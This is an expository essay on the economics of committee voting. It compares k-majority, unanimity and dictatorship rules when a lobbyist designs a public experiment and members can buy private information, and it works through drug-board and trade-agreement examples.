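# Persuading a Voting Committee Whose Members Can Investigate: A Comparison of Voting Rules

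## The committee, the lobbyist and how beliefs are updated

Committees often have to decide on proposals whose consequences nobody knows in advance, such as approving a medicine, passing a bill or convicting a defendant. The formal study of such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who asked in 1785 how well a majority vote pools what individual members know. More recently, economists and political scientists have also studied where members get their information. Members can do their own research, which takes time and effort, or rely on outsiders who want a particular decision and choose what evidence to produce. The voting rule affects both sources, so a rule that pools existing opinions well may still leave a committee badly informed.

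Suppose a firm has applied to a drug regulator with a five-member board to sell a new medicine. At the outset, neither the board nor the firm knows whether the medicine does more good than harm. The firm commissions a trial, and the result becomes public. Each board member may then investigate on her own, for example by reading the older literature or paying a statistician, and she keeps what she finds to herself. The board then votes on the application.

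### The game

*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) models this situation as a game. A committee of N members must enact or block a policy (in the example, enacting means approving the medicine). If the committee blocks the policy, every member gets 0. If it enacts a good policy, member i gains u_i, which can differ between members. If it enacts a bad policy, member i loses 1.

Members would therefore all agree if they knew the truth. They differ in how sure they need to be. A member who believes that the policy is good with probability q expects q·u_i − (1 − q) from enacting it, and this is zero or more when q is at least

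t_i = 1 / (1 + u_i).

This is her indifference threshold. A member with u = 1/4 thinks the harm from approving a bad medicine is four times the benefit from approving a good one, so her threshold is 0.8. With u = 2/3 the threshold is 0.6, and with u = 1 it is 0.5.

The lobbyist, here the firm, wants the committee to enact the policy whether it is good or bad. Everyone starts with the same prior belief p that it is good. The lobbyist moves first and chooses an experiment, meaning any test where everyone knows beforehand how likely each result is if the policy is good and if it is bad. The experiment costs the lobbyist nothing. Everyone sees the result and updates from p to a shared interim belief r. Each member may then run a private experiment, at a cost that depends on how much she learns, and she updates from r to her own posterior belief q. Finally, all members vote at the same time.

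The voting rule is set before any of this happens. Under a k-majority rule, the committee enacts the policy if at least k of the N members vote yes. On a board of five, k = 3 is simple majority and k = 5 is unanimity, which gives every member a veto. Under a dictatorship, only one named member's vote affects the outcome. A regulator is a dictatorship in this technical sense if its statute leaves the decision to the chair and the rest of the board only advises.

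Akkar looks for equilibria of the game, which are combinations of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. If there are several, Akkar selects the one in which the committee is most likely to enact the policy, called the lobbyist-preferred equilibrium. This choice also settles ties, because a decision-maker exactly at her threshold then enacts.

### What a trial can do to beliefs

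Suppose that the firm's trial is right 80 percent of the time. A good medicine passes with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If the prior is 0.4, what should the board believe after a pass? Bayes' rule takes the chance that the medicine is good and passes, and divides it by the chance of a pass from any medicine, good or bad:

P(good | pass) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

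The same calculation after a fail gives 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14.

The medicine passes with probability 0.44 and fails with probability 0.56. Weighting the belief after each result by the probability of that result gives an average of 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40, which is the prior. The average equals the prior whatever the numbers are. The probability of a pass times the belief after a pass is the probability that the medicine is good and passes, and the same product for a fail is the probability that it is good and fails. A good medicine must either pass or fail, so the two products add up to the probability that it is good. If a board expects a trial to raise its confidence on average, its current confidence is therefore too low.

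Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a spread of beliefs that averages to the prior "Bayes plausible". They also prove the converse, that every Bayes-plausible spread can be produced by some experiment. This matters more for the lobbyist, who can choose directly among spreads of beliefs around p and work out the trial's sample size and endpoints afterwards. To produce belief q with probability τ, the test must give the matching result with probability qτ/p when the policy is good and (1 − q)τ/(1 − p) when it is bad.

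The board has to be able to trust the reported result. In the model the lobbyist commits, which means that it announces the experiment before running it and then publishes the result, whatever it is. It can choose a weak or lopsided test, but it cannot hide a failure or report it as a success. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that drug trials come fairly close to this, because the major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if it was publicly registered before the first patient enrolled, and firms must submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration ahead of time.

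Commitment is a strong assumption, but the results also hold under a weaker one. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the firm sees the result first and can withhold it but not forge it. The board knows which trial the firm ran, so it can treat silence as bad news. A lobbyist with no power to commit can gain no more from any other form of communication than it would under commitment.

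### One member who cannot investigate

Suppose for now that the board has only one member, with u = 1/4, and that she cannot investigate. Her threshold is 0.8 and the prior is 0.4, so without a trial she blocks. The trial that is right 80 percent of the time does not help the firm, because even a pass raises her belief only to 0.73. A perfect trial would win approval whenever the medicine is good, which has probability 0.4.

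The firm can do better than a perfect trial. Its best experiment leaves the member with a belief of either 0 or 0.8. These must average to her prior of 0.4, so each occurs half the time. By the recipe above, a good medicine then passes with probability 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1, and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 1/6. The member approves the medicine whenever it passes, which happens with probability 0.5.

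No experiment can make the member enact more than half the time, because she enacts only at beliefs of 0.8 or higher and her beliefs must average 0.4. For any prior p below the threshold t, the same reasoning gives a maximum probability of p/t. Kamenica and Gentzkow find this maximum using a graph of the probability of enactment against the member's belief, which is 0 for beliefs below 0.8 and 1 from 0.8 upward. If an experiment splits the prior into two beliefs, a straight line joins the points on the graph at those beliefs, and its height at the prior is the probability of enactment. The line that is highest at the prior of 0.4 runs from belief 0 to belief 0.8, and its height there is 0.5.

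| Trial | Enacts if good | Enacts if bad | Enacts overall | Member's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm's best | 1 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best trial has two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow trace to general principles. First, when the member blocks, she is certain that the policy is bad. If some good medicines failed the trial, the firm could redesign it so that they passed, which would produce more passes and make each pass more convincing. Second, when she enacts, she is indifferent between enacting and blocking. If a pass raised her belief that the medicine is good to 0.85, above the point of indifference, the firm could let a few more bad medicines pass and she would still enact.

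Because of the second feature, the member gains nothing from the evidence. With probability 0.4 the medicine is good and she approves it, gaining 1/4, which adds 0.1 to her expected payoff. With probability 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 the medicine is bad but she still approves it, losing 1, which subtracts 0.1. Her expected payoff is therefore zero, the same as if she had blocked without looking at any trial. After a fail she blocks, as she would have without the trial, and after a pass she is indifferent between approving and blocking, so the trial never leads her to a choice she strictly prefers to blocking. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, reach the same conclusion for a lone voter when the truth can take any finite number of values instead of two.

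She is not fooled, because she knows the design and the firm's motive and updates correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a starker example. A judge thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. When the prosecutor designs the investigation, the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants.

The result depends on the decision being yes or no. Any belief between 0 and 0.8 leads to the same refusal, so the firm loses nothing by pushing the member's belief down to 0, and doing so lets it make passes more frequent. Kamenica and Gentzkow also study a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale and wants to match an unknown best level. In that case, the lobbyist funds either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely its own ideal policy follows the best level, except in a knife-edge case where all studies serve it equally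 well. A drug approval or a vote on a bill is closer to the yes-or-no case.

The result also assumes that the member has no other source of evidence. At a belief of 0.8 she is indifferent about whether to block, so even a little more information would be valuable to her, because it might give her a reason to block. If she can buy such information, the firm's best trial changes.

### When a vote matters

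A member is pivotal when her vote changes the outcome, given the other votes. Under a k-majority rule, she is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the others vote yes. Under unanimity, she is pivotal only when all the others vote yes. If one member is a dictator, she is always pivotal and the others never are.

A member's vote affects the outcome, and so her payoff, only if she is pivotal, meaning that the others' votes make hers decisive. Her expected gain from voting yes rather than no is therefore the probability that she is pivotal, multiplied by what she expects to gain from enacting the policy when she is. Because the probability is never negative, her choice depends only on whether she expects enactment to benefit her in those cases. She should vote yes if the policy is good with probability at least t_i, given everything she knows and supposing that she is pivotal, however unlikely she thinks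 that is.

A committee member who considers when her vote matters may vote against her own evidence. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999), a survey of the field, gives an example. Three jurors initially think guilt and innocence equally likely. Each privately sees one clue, which points the right way with probability 0.8, and each wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above 0.7. Conviction requires all three votes. Suppose two jurors vote as their clues point, and the third has a clue pointing to innocence. Her vote matters only if the other two vote to convict, which means both have clues pointing to guilt. One of those clues offsets hers, and the other puts the probability of guilt at 0.8, so she should vote to convict. Under simple majority, her vote matters only when the other two disagree. Their clues then cancel out, and she can follow her own.

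Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that simply voting on one's own information need not be an equilibrium, even when all members want the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, found that requiring a jury to be unanimous, usually defended as a protection for the innocent, may produce a high probability of convicting an innocent defendant and of acquitting a guilty one.

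The complication comes from private information. If all the evidence is public, a member learns nothing from the other votes and, as Alonso and Câmara note, can ignore whether she is pivotal. Once members have to spend time or money to learn more, being pivotal matters in a second way, because a member whose vote seldom decides the outcome has little reason to investigate.

Two lines of research have given different answers to whether a committee should require wide agreement before it enacts a policy. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studied identical members who gather costly information without a lobbyist, and found that requiring a large majority to overturn the status quo can be optimal only if the information available to each member is accurate enough. Alonso and Câmara studied a politician who designs a public experiment for voters who cannot investigate.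 When voters' preferences are as closely aligned as those of the members here, every voter likes unanimity at least as well as any other k-majority rule, because under unanimity the politician has to satisfy the voter who is hardest to convince. In the one-member example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 would raise the chance that the firm's best trial lets a bad medicine through from one in six to four in nine.

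Many real committees can investigate for themselves and also face outsiders who try to persuade them. Akkar observes that regulatory agencies have staff who do research and also receive comments from the industries they regulate. Akkar's 2025 theorem concerns this combination. If a firm designs the trial and the board's five members can also check the medicine themselves, should approval take three votes or all five?

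## Committees that must pay for information, with no lobbyist

Without the firm's trial, the board in the drug example would know only what its members found out for themselves. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument that such a committee can decide well. If each member picks the right side with the same probability, above one half, and members err independently, a simple majority is more reliable than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the committee grows. For example, if each member is right 60 percent of the time, a committee of three is right about 65 percent of the time, a committee of five about 68 percent, and a committee of 101 about 98 percent.

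The theorem takes the 60 percent as given. A board member who has to read the literature or pay a statistician to reach it will first ask whether doing so is worth the trouble, which depends on how many others are on the board.

### Free-riding on colleagues' research

Suppose the medicine is equally likely to be good or bad, and every member has u = 1, so she gains 1 if a good medicine is approved and loses 1 if a bad one is. For a fee, each member can commission a private check that is right with probability 0.6. A member deciding alone would raise her expected payoff, before the fee, from 0 to 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 by following the check. On a board of three that decides by simple majority, her vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree. If both follow their own checks, they disagree with probability 0.48, so her check is worth 0.048 to her. On a board of five, it is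 worth 0.035.

At a fee of 0.04, all three members of the small board would pay, but not all five members of the larger one would. If four had paid, the fifth would not, because her check would be worth only 0.035 to her. It would be worth the same to each of the other four, so its total value to the board would be about 0.17, more than four times the fee.

*Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009), a survey of this literature, describes information gathering as a free-rider problem. Everyone on the committee shares the benefit of better evidence, but the member who gathers it bears the whole cost, so committees gather too little. The shortfall usually grows with the size of the committee. The survey cites examples by Mukhopadhaya in which a larger committee, voting by simple majority, reaches the right decision less often than a smaller one.

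*A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2007) studies identical members who can each buy one signal at a fixed cost and who then take the best decision given all the signals bought. Up to a certain size, every member buys a signal, and adding members improves welfare. Beyond that size some members don't buy one, and the best size is either that limit or one more. If the value of an extra signal falls quickly enough, making the committee too large does little harm, because even the worst equilibrium of an oversized committee does better than a committee two members short of the best size. Some normally distributed signals meet this condition, but a simple right-or-wrong signal like the check above does not.

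How the cost rises with the amount learned also matters. Koriyama and Szentes discuss work by Martinelli in which members choose how much to learn, and the first small amount of information costs almost nothing. Each member of a large committee then learns very little, but the majority is still almost certain to be right because there are so many members.

### Persico's condition for near-unanimity

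The voting rule gives a designer another way to influence effort. In Persico's model, the designer chooses how many members will serve and how many yes votes they need to overturn the status quo. Members have the same preferences. Each decides whether to pay a fixed cost for a signal that points to one of the two options and is right with a known probability that is the same for everyone. Members can't see whether others have paid or what they learned, and they vote without discussing the case. *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (Persico 2000), an earlier version of the work, describes the aim as finding the voting mechanism that produces the most informed decision.

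Persico's main result, that a rule close to unanimity can be optimal only if signals are accurate enough, holds regardless of the members' preferences and the cost of a signal. In the earlier version of the paper, Persico reports that the results are robust when members differ. Li and Suen add that, in the model, the best threshold is the one a statistician would choose for the signals the committee has collected, so the designer does not gain by moving the threshold to make members work harder.

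An example with five members who all pay for a check and vote according to its result shows why accuracy matters for unanimity. The table gives each member's probability of being pivotal, which under unanimity is higher if the medicine is good.

| Accuracy of each check | Pivotal under simple majority | Pivotal under unanimity, good medicine | Pivotal under unanimity, bad medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
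| 0.6 | 0.346 | 0.130 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.656 | 0.0001 |

When checks are unreliable, a member has much more influence under simple majority than under unanimity, because four colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time often split evenly and seldom all agree. When checks are reliable, the four rarely split evenly. If the medicine is good, they usually all vote yes, which under unanimity leaves the decision to the fifth member. Koriyama and Szentes give this as the intuition for Persico's result.

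Even if she is often pivotal, a member has no reason to buy a check unless its result could change her vote. At accuracy 0.9, four yes votes move even odds to 6,561 to 1 in favour of the medicine, and an unfavourable check would only bring them back to 729 to 1. Unless approving a bad medicine is more than 729 times as harmful as blocking a good one, she should vote yes whatever her check shows, so she has no reason to buy it. Accuracy is therefore necessary for unanimity to work well here, but far from sufficient.

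At accuracy 0.6 the odds are less lopsided. They are about 3.4 to 1 if her own check is unfavourable and the other four are favourable, and 7.6 to 1 if all five are favourable. A member with a threshold of 0.8, who needs odds of 4 to 1, would therefore let her check decide her vote. Unanimity is then the right standard for judging five checks, but a different board might still serve the designer better than a board of five under unanimity.

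If two more people are available, the designer can get more information than five members provide under unanimity by appointing seven and requiring six yes votes. The standard of evidence is unchanged, since approval still takes five more favourable checks than unfavourable ones. A member is now pivotal when exactly five of the other six vote yes, which has probability 0.187 if the medicine is good and 0.037 if it is bad. Both probabilities are 1.44 times what they were with five members under unanimity, so a check is worth 1.44 times as much to her. If five members would pay a given fee under unanimity, seven would pay it under the new rule, and the board would decide on seven checks instead of five.

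For checks of accuracy a, the multiplier is 6a(1 − a), regardless of the fee or the members' preferences. It drops below 1 only when accuracy exceeds about 0.79. At lower accuracy, five members under unanimity cannot be the best arrangement. For a twelve-person jury, the multiplier is 13a(1 − a), which drops below 1 only when accuracy exceeds about 0.92.

### Rules that sometimes go against the evidence

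Persico considered only rules that require a fixed number of yes votes. Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, kept the identical members and fixed cost but allowed the designer any rule that turns members' reports into a probability of each decision. Because the designer cannot see who has investigated, each member must prefer paying for a signal and reporting it honestly to paying nothing and always giving the same report. The best of these rules often departs from what the collected evidence supports.

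A rule that deliberately makes worse use of members' evidence can lead to better decisions, because it can give members more reason to pay for checks. Suppose that u = 1 and the odds are even, as before, and that a check is right with probability 0.8 and costs 0.048. On a board of five under simple majority, a check is worth 0.046 to each member, slightly too little for all five to pay. A board of three would pay, and would be right 89.6 percent of the time. If the designer instead commits the board of five to a rule that reverses a 3–2 vote one time in ten, a check is worth 0.050, so all five pay and the board is right 92.7 percent of the time.

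Under simple majority, a member's vote changes the outcome only when the other four split 2–2, which has probability 0.154. The new rule also gives her some influence when they split 3–1, which has probability 0.435, because her vote then decides whether the result is 3–2, which can be overridden, or 4–1, which stands. A 3–2 vote is also the weakest evidence the board can have, so overriding it does the least damage. Gerardi and Yariv describe the designer's problem as finding the distortions that improve incentives most for each unit of decision quality lost. If members could prove that they had investigated, a large enough committee would not need such distortions.

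A legislature seems unlikely to adopt a rule that sometimes reverses close votes at random. Li and Suen describe a more familiar distortion, from earlier work by Li in which everyone can see the evidence once members have gathered it. A committee that starts out leaning towards one option can commit itself to demanding slightly more evidence for that option than it will want afterwards. Members then work harder to gather evidence because the outcome is less certain in advance. Li and Suen suggest this as a reason for the high standard of proof in criminal trials, where jurors may start out inclined to convict. The argument supports a tougher test for enacting only if the committee leans towards enacting, and a slightly easier test if it leans towards blocking.

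Gerardi and Yariv also let the designer choose the committee's size. The best size can rise or fall as signals become more accurate, because a more accurate signal is worth more but leaves less for the next member to add.

### Talking first, or asking one member at a time

Real boards usually discuss a case before they vote. Gerardi and Yariv (2002), in *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is*, proved that when a committee's n members can talk before voting, every k-majority rule from k = 2 to k = n − 1 allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes, whatever private information the members hold.

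The proof relies on unanimous votes. Suppose members of a five-person board can reach some outcome under simple majority. They could instead share their information, agree on the decision that majority voting would have produced, and all vote for it. If the rule requires two, three or four yes votes, no single member can change a 5–0 result, so nobody has a reason to switch their vote. Under unanimity the argument fails for approvals, because a single no vote blocks them. Every outcome possible under unanimity is therefore also possible under the intermediate rules, but unanimity sometimes allows fewer outcomes, for example when one member would veto every approval regardless of the evidence.

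The equivalence is between sets of possible outcomes, some of them poor, and a designer cannot use it to predict which one a committee will reach. But it does give the designer less reason to worry about whether a board that talks freely should require three votes or four. Members in Persico's and Akkar's models have no such discussion, which is one reason the exact number of votes matters so much there.

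A designer can also control when members investigate. Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, looked for the mechanism that maximises the welfare of members who have identical preferences and can each acquire a costly, imperfect signal. In the best mechanism, the designer picks members at random, one at a time, and asks each to investigate and report. No member knows her place in the order or what earlier members reported, and in equilibrium each one investigates when asked and reports truthfully.

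The secrecy preserves the incentive to investigate. A member who knew that the first four reports all agreed would see little use in paying for a fifth, but if she knows nothing about them, she has to allow that hers could be decisive. Asking in sequence also lets the designer stop once there is enough evidence, so the remaining members pay nothing. Akkar notes that whether the best sequential rule always follows the collected evidence depends again on the cost of information.

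### Members who want different things

So far the members have shared the same preferences, but Akkar's members do not, and disagreement changes who is willing to investigate. In *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao 2018), members weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Each buys a signal as precise as she likes, at a cost proportional to its precision. Everyone sees all the signals before the vote, so the outcome is always the one a particular member wants. This decisive member is the most sceptical one if approval requires unanimity, and the one in the middle under simple majority on a board of five.

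When members share evidence, they may investigate to persuade each other as well as to avoid mistakes. For example, a member who wants the medicine approved may pay for good evidence to try to change the mind of a sceptical decisive colleague. So if the decisive member's preferences stay fixed, moving the other members' preferences further apart never reduces investigation and sometimes increases it.

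Zhao finds that the rule producing the most investigation is always one of the two unanimous rules, unanimity to enact or unanimity to block. The other can produce the least. If every member leans towards blocking, requiring all five votes for approval works best, because the most sceptical member decides and the least sceptical one does the research needed to win her over. If every member leans towards approval, requiring all five votes for approval works worst. The most sceptical member then decides and is also the only one who investigates, so she has nobody to persuade.

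If the designer can also choose the members, Zhao finds that the best committee requires unanimity to overturn the status quo. One member moderately favours the status quo, and all the others are extremely opposed to it. On a drug board where the status quo is refusal, four enthusiasts would collect the evidence and have to convince one mild sceptic.

This is the strongest case for unanimity in the literature on committees without lobbyists, but it relies on members sharing what they find, because an enthusiast cannot persuade a sceptic with evidence the sceptic never sees. In Akkar's model, members keep their findings private, and Zhao needs further conditions to extend the results to that case.

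Members may also want to learn about different things. In *The Optimality of Majority Rule* (Bobkova 2024), voters divide their attention between a proposal's objective quality, which matters to everyone, and how well it suits them personally. The further the required number of votes is from a simple majority, the less voters learn about quality and the more their beliefs about it differ. Simple majority is the only such rule that gives voters the highest expected payoff before they know anything, and the only one that pools all the information in large elections.

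This may be because, under a rule close to unanimity, a vote matters only when nearly everyone else is in favour, which is itself a strong sign that the proposal is good. The voter therefore spends her effort on finding out whether it suits her. An earlier version, Bobkova's *Two-Dimensional Information Acquisition in Committees*, adds that the choice of rule can substantially change how often a committee adopts a poor proposal or rejects a good one. In Akkar's model, members all agree on which policies are good, so they cannot shift their attention to whether a proposal suits them personally.

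### The advice to a designer

This literature offers no single voting rule for the drug board's statute. Akkar reads it as showing that the best rule generally depends on the members, especially on how accurate their information is and what it costs them. A designer would need to know both before choosing whether to require three votes or five, and neither is easy to measure in advance. The usual warning is against requiring five, because a member who expects a colleague to block anyway has little reason to do her own research. Two exceptions are Zhao's divided committee and a board whose checks are highly reliable and whose members are very afraid of approving a bad medicine.

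All of this advice treats the members' own research as the only evidence, with no firm designing a trial to win their votes.

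## A lobbyist's public experiment when members cannot investigate

At the opposite extreme, the committee's only evidence comes from the lobbyist. Alonso and Câmara's examples are jurors, who cannot order their own tests, and company boards, which rely on reports that the chief executive commissions. In their model, the lobbyist is a politician who wants a proposal passed, and the voters decide by a k-majority rule.

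### Three members and one trial

For example, a drug board might have three members and a prior of 0.4. The lenient member has u = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the middle member has u = 2/3 and a threshold of 0.6, and the strict member has u = 1/4 and a threshold of 0.8. Because the firm's trial is public and the only evidence, all three hold the same belief after seeing the result and differ only in whether that belief meets their threshold.

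If approval requires one vote, the firm needs to raise the belief only to 0.5. Two votes require a belief of 0.6, and three require 0.8. Under any k-majority rule, the firm has to reach the k-th lowest threshold, so its problem is the same as persuading a single member with that threshold. If the required belief is t, the committee approves the medicine with probability 0.4/t, and always approves it when it is good.

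| Votes required | Belief needed | Enacts overall | Enacts if bad | Lenient member's payoff | Middle member's payoff | Strict member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0 | −0.133 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.133 | 0 | −0.167 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0 |

The board approves every good medicine under all three rules, so the rule affects only how many bad ones get through. This is why even the lenient member does best when the strict member has a veto. The lenient member would approve at a belief of 0.5, but she loses no good medicines by waiting for 0.8, because the firm redesigns its trial to reach that level.

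Under unanimity, the board approves whenever the belief is at least 0.8, because below that the strict member votes no. If the statute made the strict member a dictator, the board would approve at the same beliefs, so the firm would run the same trial and every member would get the same payoff. Likewise, simple majority is equivalent to dictatorship by the middle member. Alonso and Câmara's *On-Line Appendix* (2019) calls such a member a representative voter. A representative voter exists for every k-majority rule if there are only two states of the world, such as the medicine being good or bad, and all members prefer to approve in the same state.

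The equivalence depends on the trial being the only evidence. If members could also check the medicine themselves, the two rules could lead to different results, because the vote of a member with a veto affects the outcome less often than a dictator's.

Alonso and Câmara assume that each member votes for the decision she expects to be better for her. This excludes equilibria where everyone votes no only because no single vote could change the result. They also assume that an indifferent member votes yes. If she voted no, the firm would have no best trial, because it would want a belief just above 0.8 and could always get closer to 0.8.

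All three members would do better still with a perfect trial, which would give them payoffs of 0.4, 0.267 and 0.1. Alonso and Câmara doubt that the members could get one by promising to block the medicine otherwise. Suppose the board decides by simple majority and the firm runs an imperfect trial that raises the belief to 0.75. The lenient and middle members would then rather approve, and nothing stops them from breaking their promise. The members could try to write the promise into a contract, but the strict member would find it hard to prove in court that the trial was not informative enough. The number of votes needed for approval is much easier to specify in a contract.

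Another option is to give the decision to somebody stricter than any member. If the decision-maker approved only when certain that the medicine was good, the firm could do no better than run a perfect trial. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that a member can always name a decision-maker, possibly an outsider, who would get her the same expected payoff as if she designed the experiment and made the decision herself.

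### A bill that every member expects to lose from

The members of the drug board agree on which medicines are good. Alonso and Câmara allow any finite number of states, so a policy can also be good for some members and bad for others. Their main example has three voters and three equally likely states. The voters could each represent an industry, voting on a trade agreement that will help one of the three industries and hurt the other two, when nobody knows which one it will help.

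| Voter | Agreement helps industry A | Agreement helps industry B | Agreement helps industry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Without evidence, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from the agreement, so all three vote no. If an experiment revealed which industry would gain, the other two voters would still vote no, and the agreement would fail under simple majority.

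The lobbyist can nevertheless get the agreement passed every time by running an experiment that reveals one of the two losing industries, each with probability one half. If it reveals C, voters A and B know that one of them will gain and that each is equally likely to be the winner. Each has an expected payoff of (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, so they pass the agreement by two votes to one. If it reveals A or B, the other two voters pass the agreement for the same reason.

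Since the agreement always passes, each voter's expected payoff before the experiment is −0.3, compared with 0 if the lobbyist had stayed away. Voters lose on average even though none of them makes a mistake. The two who vote yes are right to expect a gain of 0.05, but the third expects to lose 1, and each voter has a one in three chance of being the third. Free evidence can leave a committee member worse off because her colleagues act on it, whereas a person deciding alone can always avoid harm by ignoring it.

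A voter votes yes only if she believes her own industry will gain with probability at least 1/2.1, or about 0.476. The experiment needs at least three possible results. With only two, some voter would be in both majorities, so her belief would be at least 0.476 after either result. This is impossible because her beliefs must average to her prior of one third. Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, solved the example numerically and also found that three results are optimal. When they allowed six or nine, their algorithm either stopped using the extra results or made them duplicates of the others.

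Under unanimity the agreement can never pass, because three probabilities of 0.476 add up to more than one. Every voter gets 0, which is better than under simple majority. Unanimity is no longer the same as dictatorship by one member, because if voter A decided alone, the lobbyist could get the agreement passed with probability (1/3)/0.476 = 0.7.

### The best experiment in two steps

A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. A straight line separates the beliefs at which a member votes yes from those at which she votes no. Her yes region is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two beliefs in it.

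Alonso and Câmara use the term "win set" for the beliefs at which at least k members vote yes. On the drug board, the win set is an interval, for example from 0.6 to 1 under simple majority. In the trade example, it consists of three small separate regions, one at the middle of each side of the triangle. The prior lies in the centre, outside all three regions, so the win set is not convex.

The lobbyist can succeed even when the committee's belief lies in a gap in the win set, as long as that belief is an average of beliefs in the win set. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that any spread of beliefs that averages to the current belief can come from some experiment, so the lobbyist can run one that always leaves the committee in the win set. It can therefore plan as if the committee would enact at every belief in the convex hull of the win set, which is the win set with its gaps filled in. In the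 trade example, the prior is already in the hull, so the lobbyist is certain to succeed.

If the prior is outside the hull, the lobbyist starts with what Alonso and Câmara call a collective experiment. If it succeeds, the belief moves to the edge of the hull. If it fails, at least N − k + 1 members, enough to block, are certain that the state is one in which they would want to block. The prior must lie on the line between these two beliefs, and the probability of success is the prior's distance from the failure belief divided by the length of the line. The lobbyist chooses the line that makes this fraction largest. With two states there is only one line, and the fraction is p/t, as it was for a single member.

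After a success, the lobbyist runs a targeted experiment that moves the belief from the edge of the hull into the win set. Different results can win over different coalitions of k members. The targeted experiment moves beliefs in a direction that is good news for some members and bad news for others, whereas the collective experiment moves them in a direction that all members consider good news if they rank the states in the same order.

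Targeting can work even on members who agree about which policies are good. In an example adapted from Alonso and Câmara, a board votes on a medicine that may be good, useless or harmful. All the members want to approve it only if it is good, and all think a harmful medicine is worse than a useless one. But the doctor mainly fears harm, the budget officer dislikes both failures about equally, and the enthusiast hardly minds either.

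| | Good | Useless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Doctor's payoff | +1 | −0.5 | −6 |
| Budget officer's payoff | +1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Enthusiast's payoff | +1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The enthusiast would approve without a trial, so under simple majority the firm needs one more vote. Suppose it tries to win over the doctor with an ordinary pass-or-fail trial. Passing every good medicine raises her expected payoff by 0.2, and passing every useless one lowers it by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The remaining 0.15 lets the firm pass harmful ones with a total probability of 0.15/6 = 0.025, so the medicine passes with probability 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.325. The same trial is also the best one for winning over the budget officer.

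The firm passes the useless medicines first because a harmful one is twelve times as bad for the doctor. Alonso and Câmara prove that this pattern holds for any single decision-maker who would block without evidence. Under the lobbyist's best experiment, she always enacts in states she likes better than some cutoff state and always blocks in states she likes less.

The firm can do better with two favourable reports, one saying that the medicine is not harmful and the other that it is not useless. The firm gives the first report to every useless medicine and a quarter of the good ones. The doctor is then just willing to approve, since she gains 0.05 from the good medicines and loses 0.05 from the useless ones. The firm gives the second report to the other three-quarters of the good medicines and to harmful ones with a total probability of 0.075, about 11 percent of all harmful medicines. The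 budget officer is just willing to approve these, gaining 0.15 from the good medicines and losing 0.15 from the harmful ones. The enthusiast votes yes after either report, and the board approves with probability 0.375 instead of 0.325.

If the firm merged the two reports, the doctor and the budget officer would both vote no. Targeting works because the firm pairs each kind of failure with the member who minds it less. Compared with no trial, the doctor loses 0.3 in expectation and the budget officer loses 0.1, even though all three members would vote the same way if they knew the truth.

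In Alonso and Câmara's own version, one vote is enough, and the third member loses 0.8 from a useless medicine and 3 from a harmful one. If each member decided alone, she would be the easiest to persuade, because the firm could get her approval with probability 0.34. Yet neither report in the firm's best trial wins her vote, because the firm does better by exploiting the disagreement between the other two members.

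### Who gains from the lobbyist's experiment

Under unanimity, the lobbyist's experiment leaves no member worse off than she would be without it. Every member has a veto, so the committee enacts only at beliefs where each member expects not to lose. In the medicine example, the firm would go back to the ordinary trial, because it would need a result that satisfies both the doctor and the budget officer. Those two members would each get 0, and the enthusiast would get 0.185, compared with 0.175 under simple majority.

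Alonso and Câmara show that under any other k-majority rule, at most k − 1 members gain from the experiment. If k members gained, the lobbyist could improve on the experiment by merging all the favourable results into one and letting through a few more bad policies, because those k members would still vote yes. On the three-member drug board, nobody gains if approval takes one vote, one member gains if it takes two, and two gain if it takes three.

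Under simple majority with an odd number of members, the remaining N − k + 1 members are themselves a majority, so a majority of the committee never benefits from the experiment. These members are strictly worse off whenever the lobbyist needs more than one kind of favourable result, as in the trade and medicine examples. In the drug board example, one kind is enough, and the middle member is neither better nor worse off.

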